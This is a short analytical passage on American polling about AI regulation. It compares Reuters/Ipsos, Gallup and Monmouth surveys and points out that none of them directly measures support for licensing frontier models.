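Americans are worried about AI and mostly favour rules for it, though their answers depend on what pollsters ask. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted from 17 to 20 September 2026 and reported by The Straits Times, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Neither question mentioned a regulator, so the poll doesn't show whether people who worry about the companies want licensing, stricter liability or simply more careful companies.

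In 2025, Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technology and national security. Asked to choose, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Because "rules" could mean anything from a privacy notice to a veto, the result doesn't measure support for licensing in particular.

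The survey question closest to licensing comes from a Monmouth University poll in January 2023. It was about a federal agency that would regulate AI in a similar way to how the FDA approves drugs and medical devices. The idea had 55% in favour and 41% against, a much smaller majority than Gallup found for rules in general. The poll is nearly four years old, and few respondents could have had a frontier model in mind when ChatGPT was two months old. None of the three surveys included a question on whether people would wait three months for a better model, or whether officials should be able to refuse one for a reason that is not on a published list.
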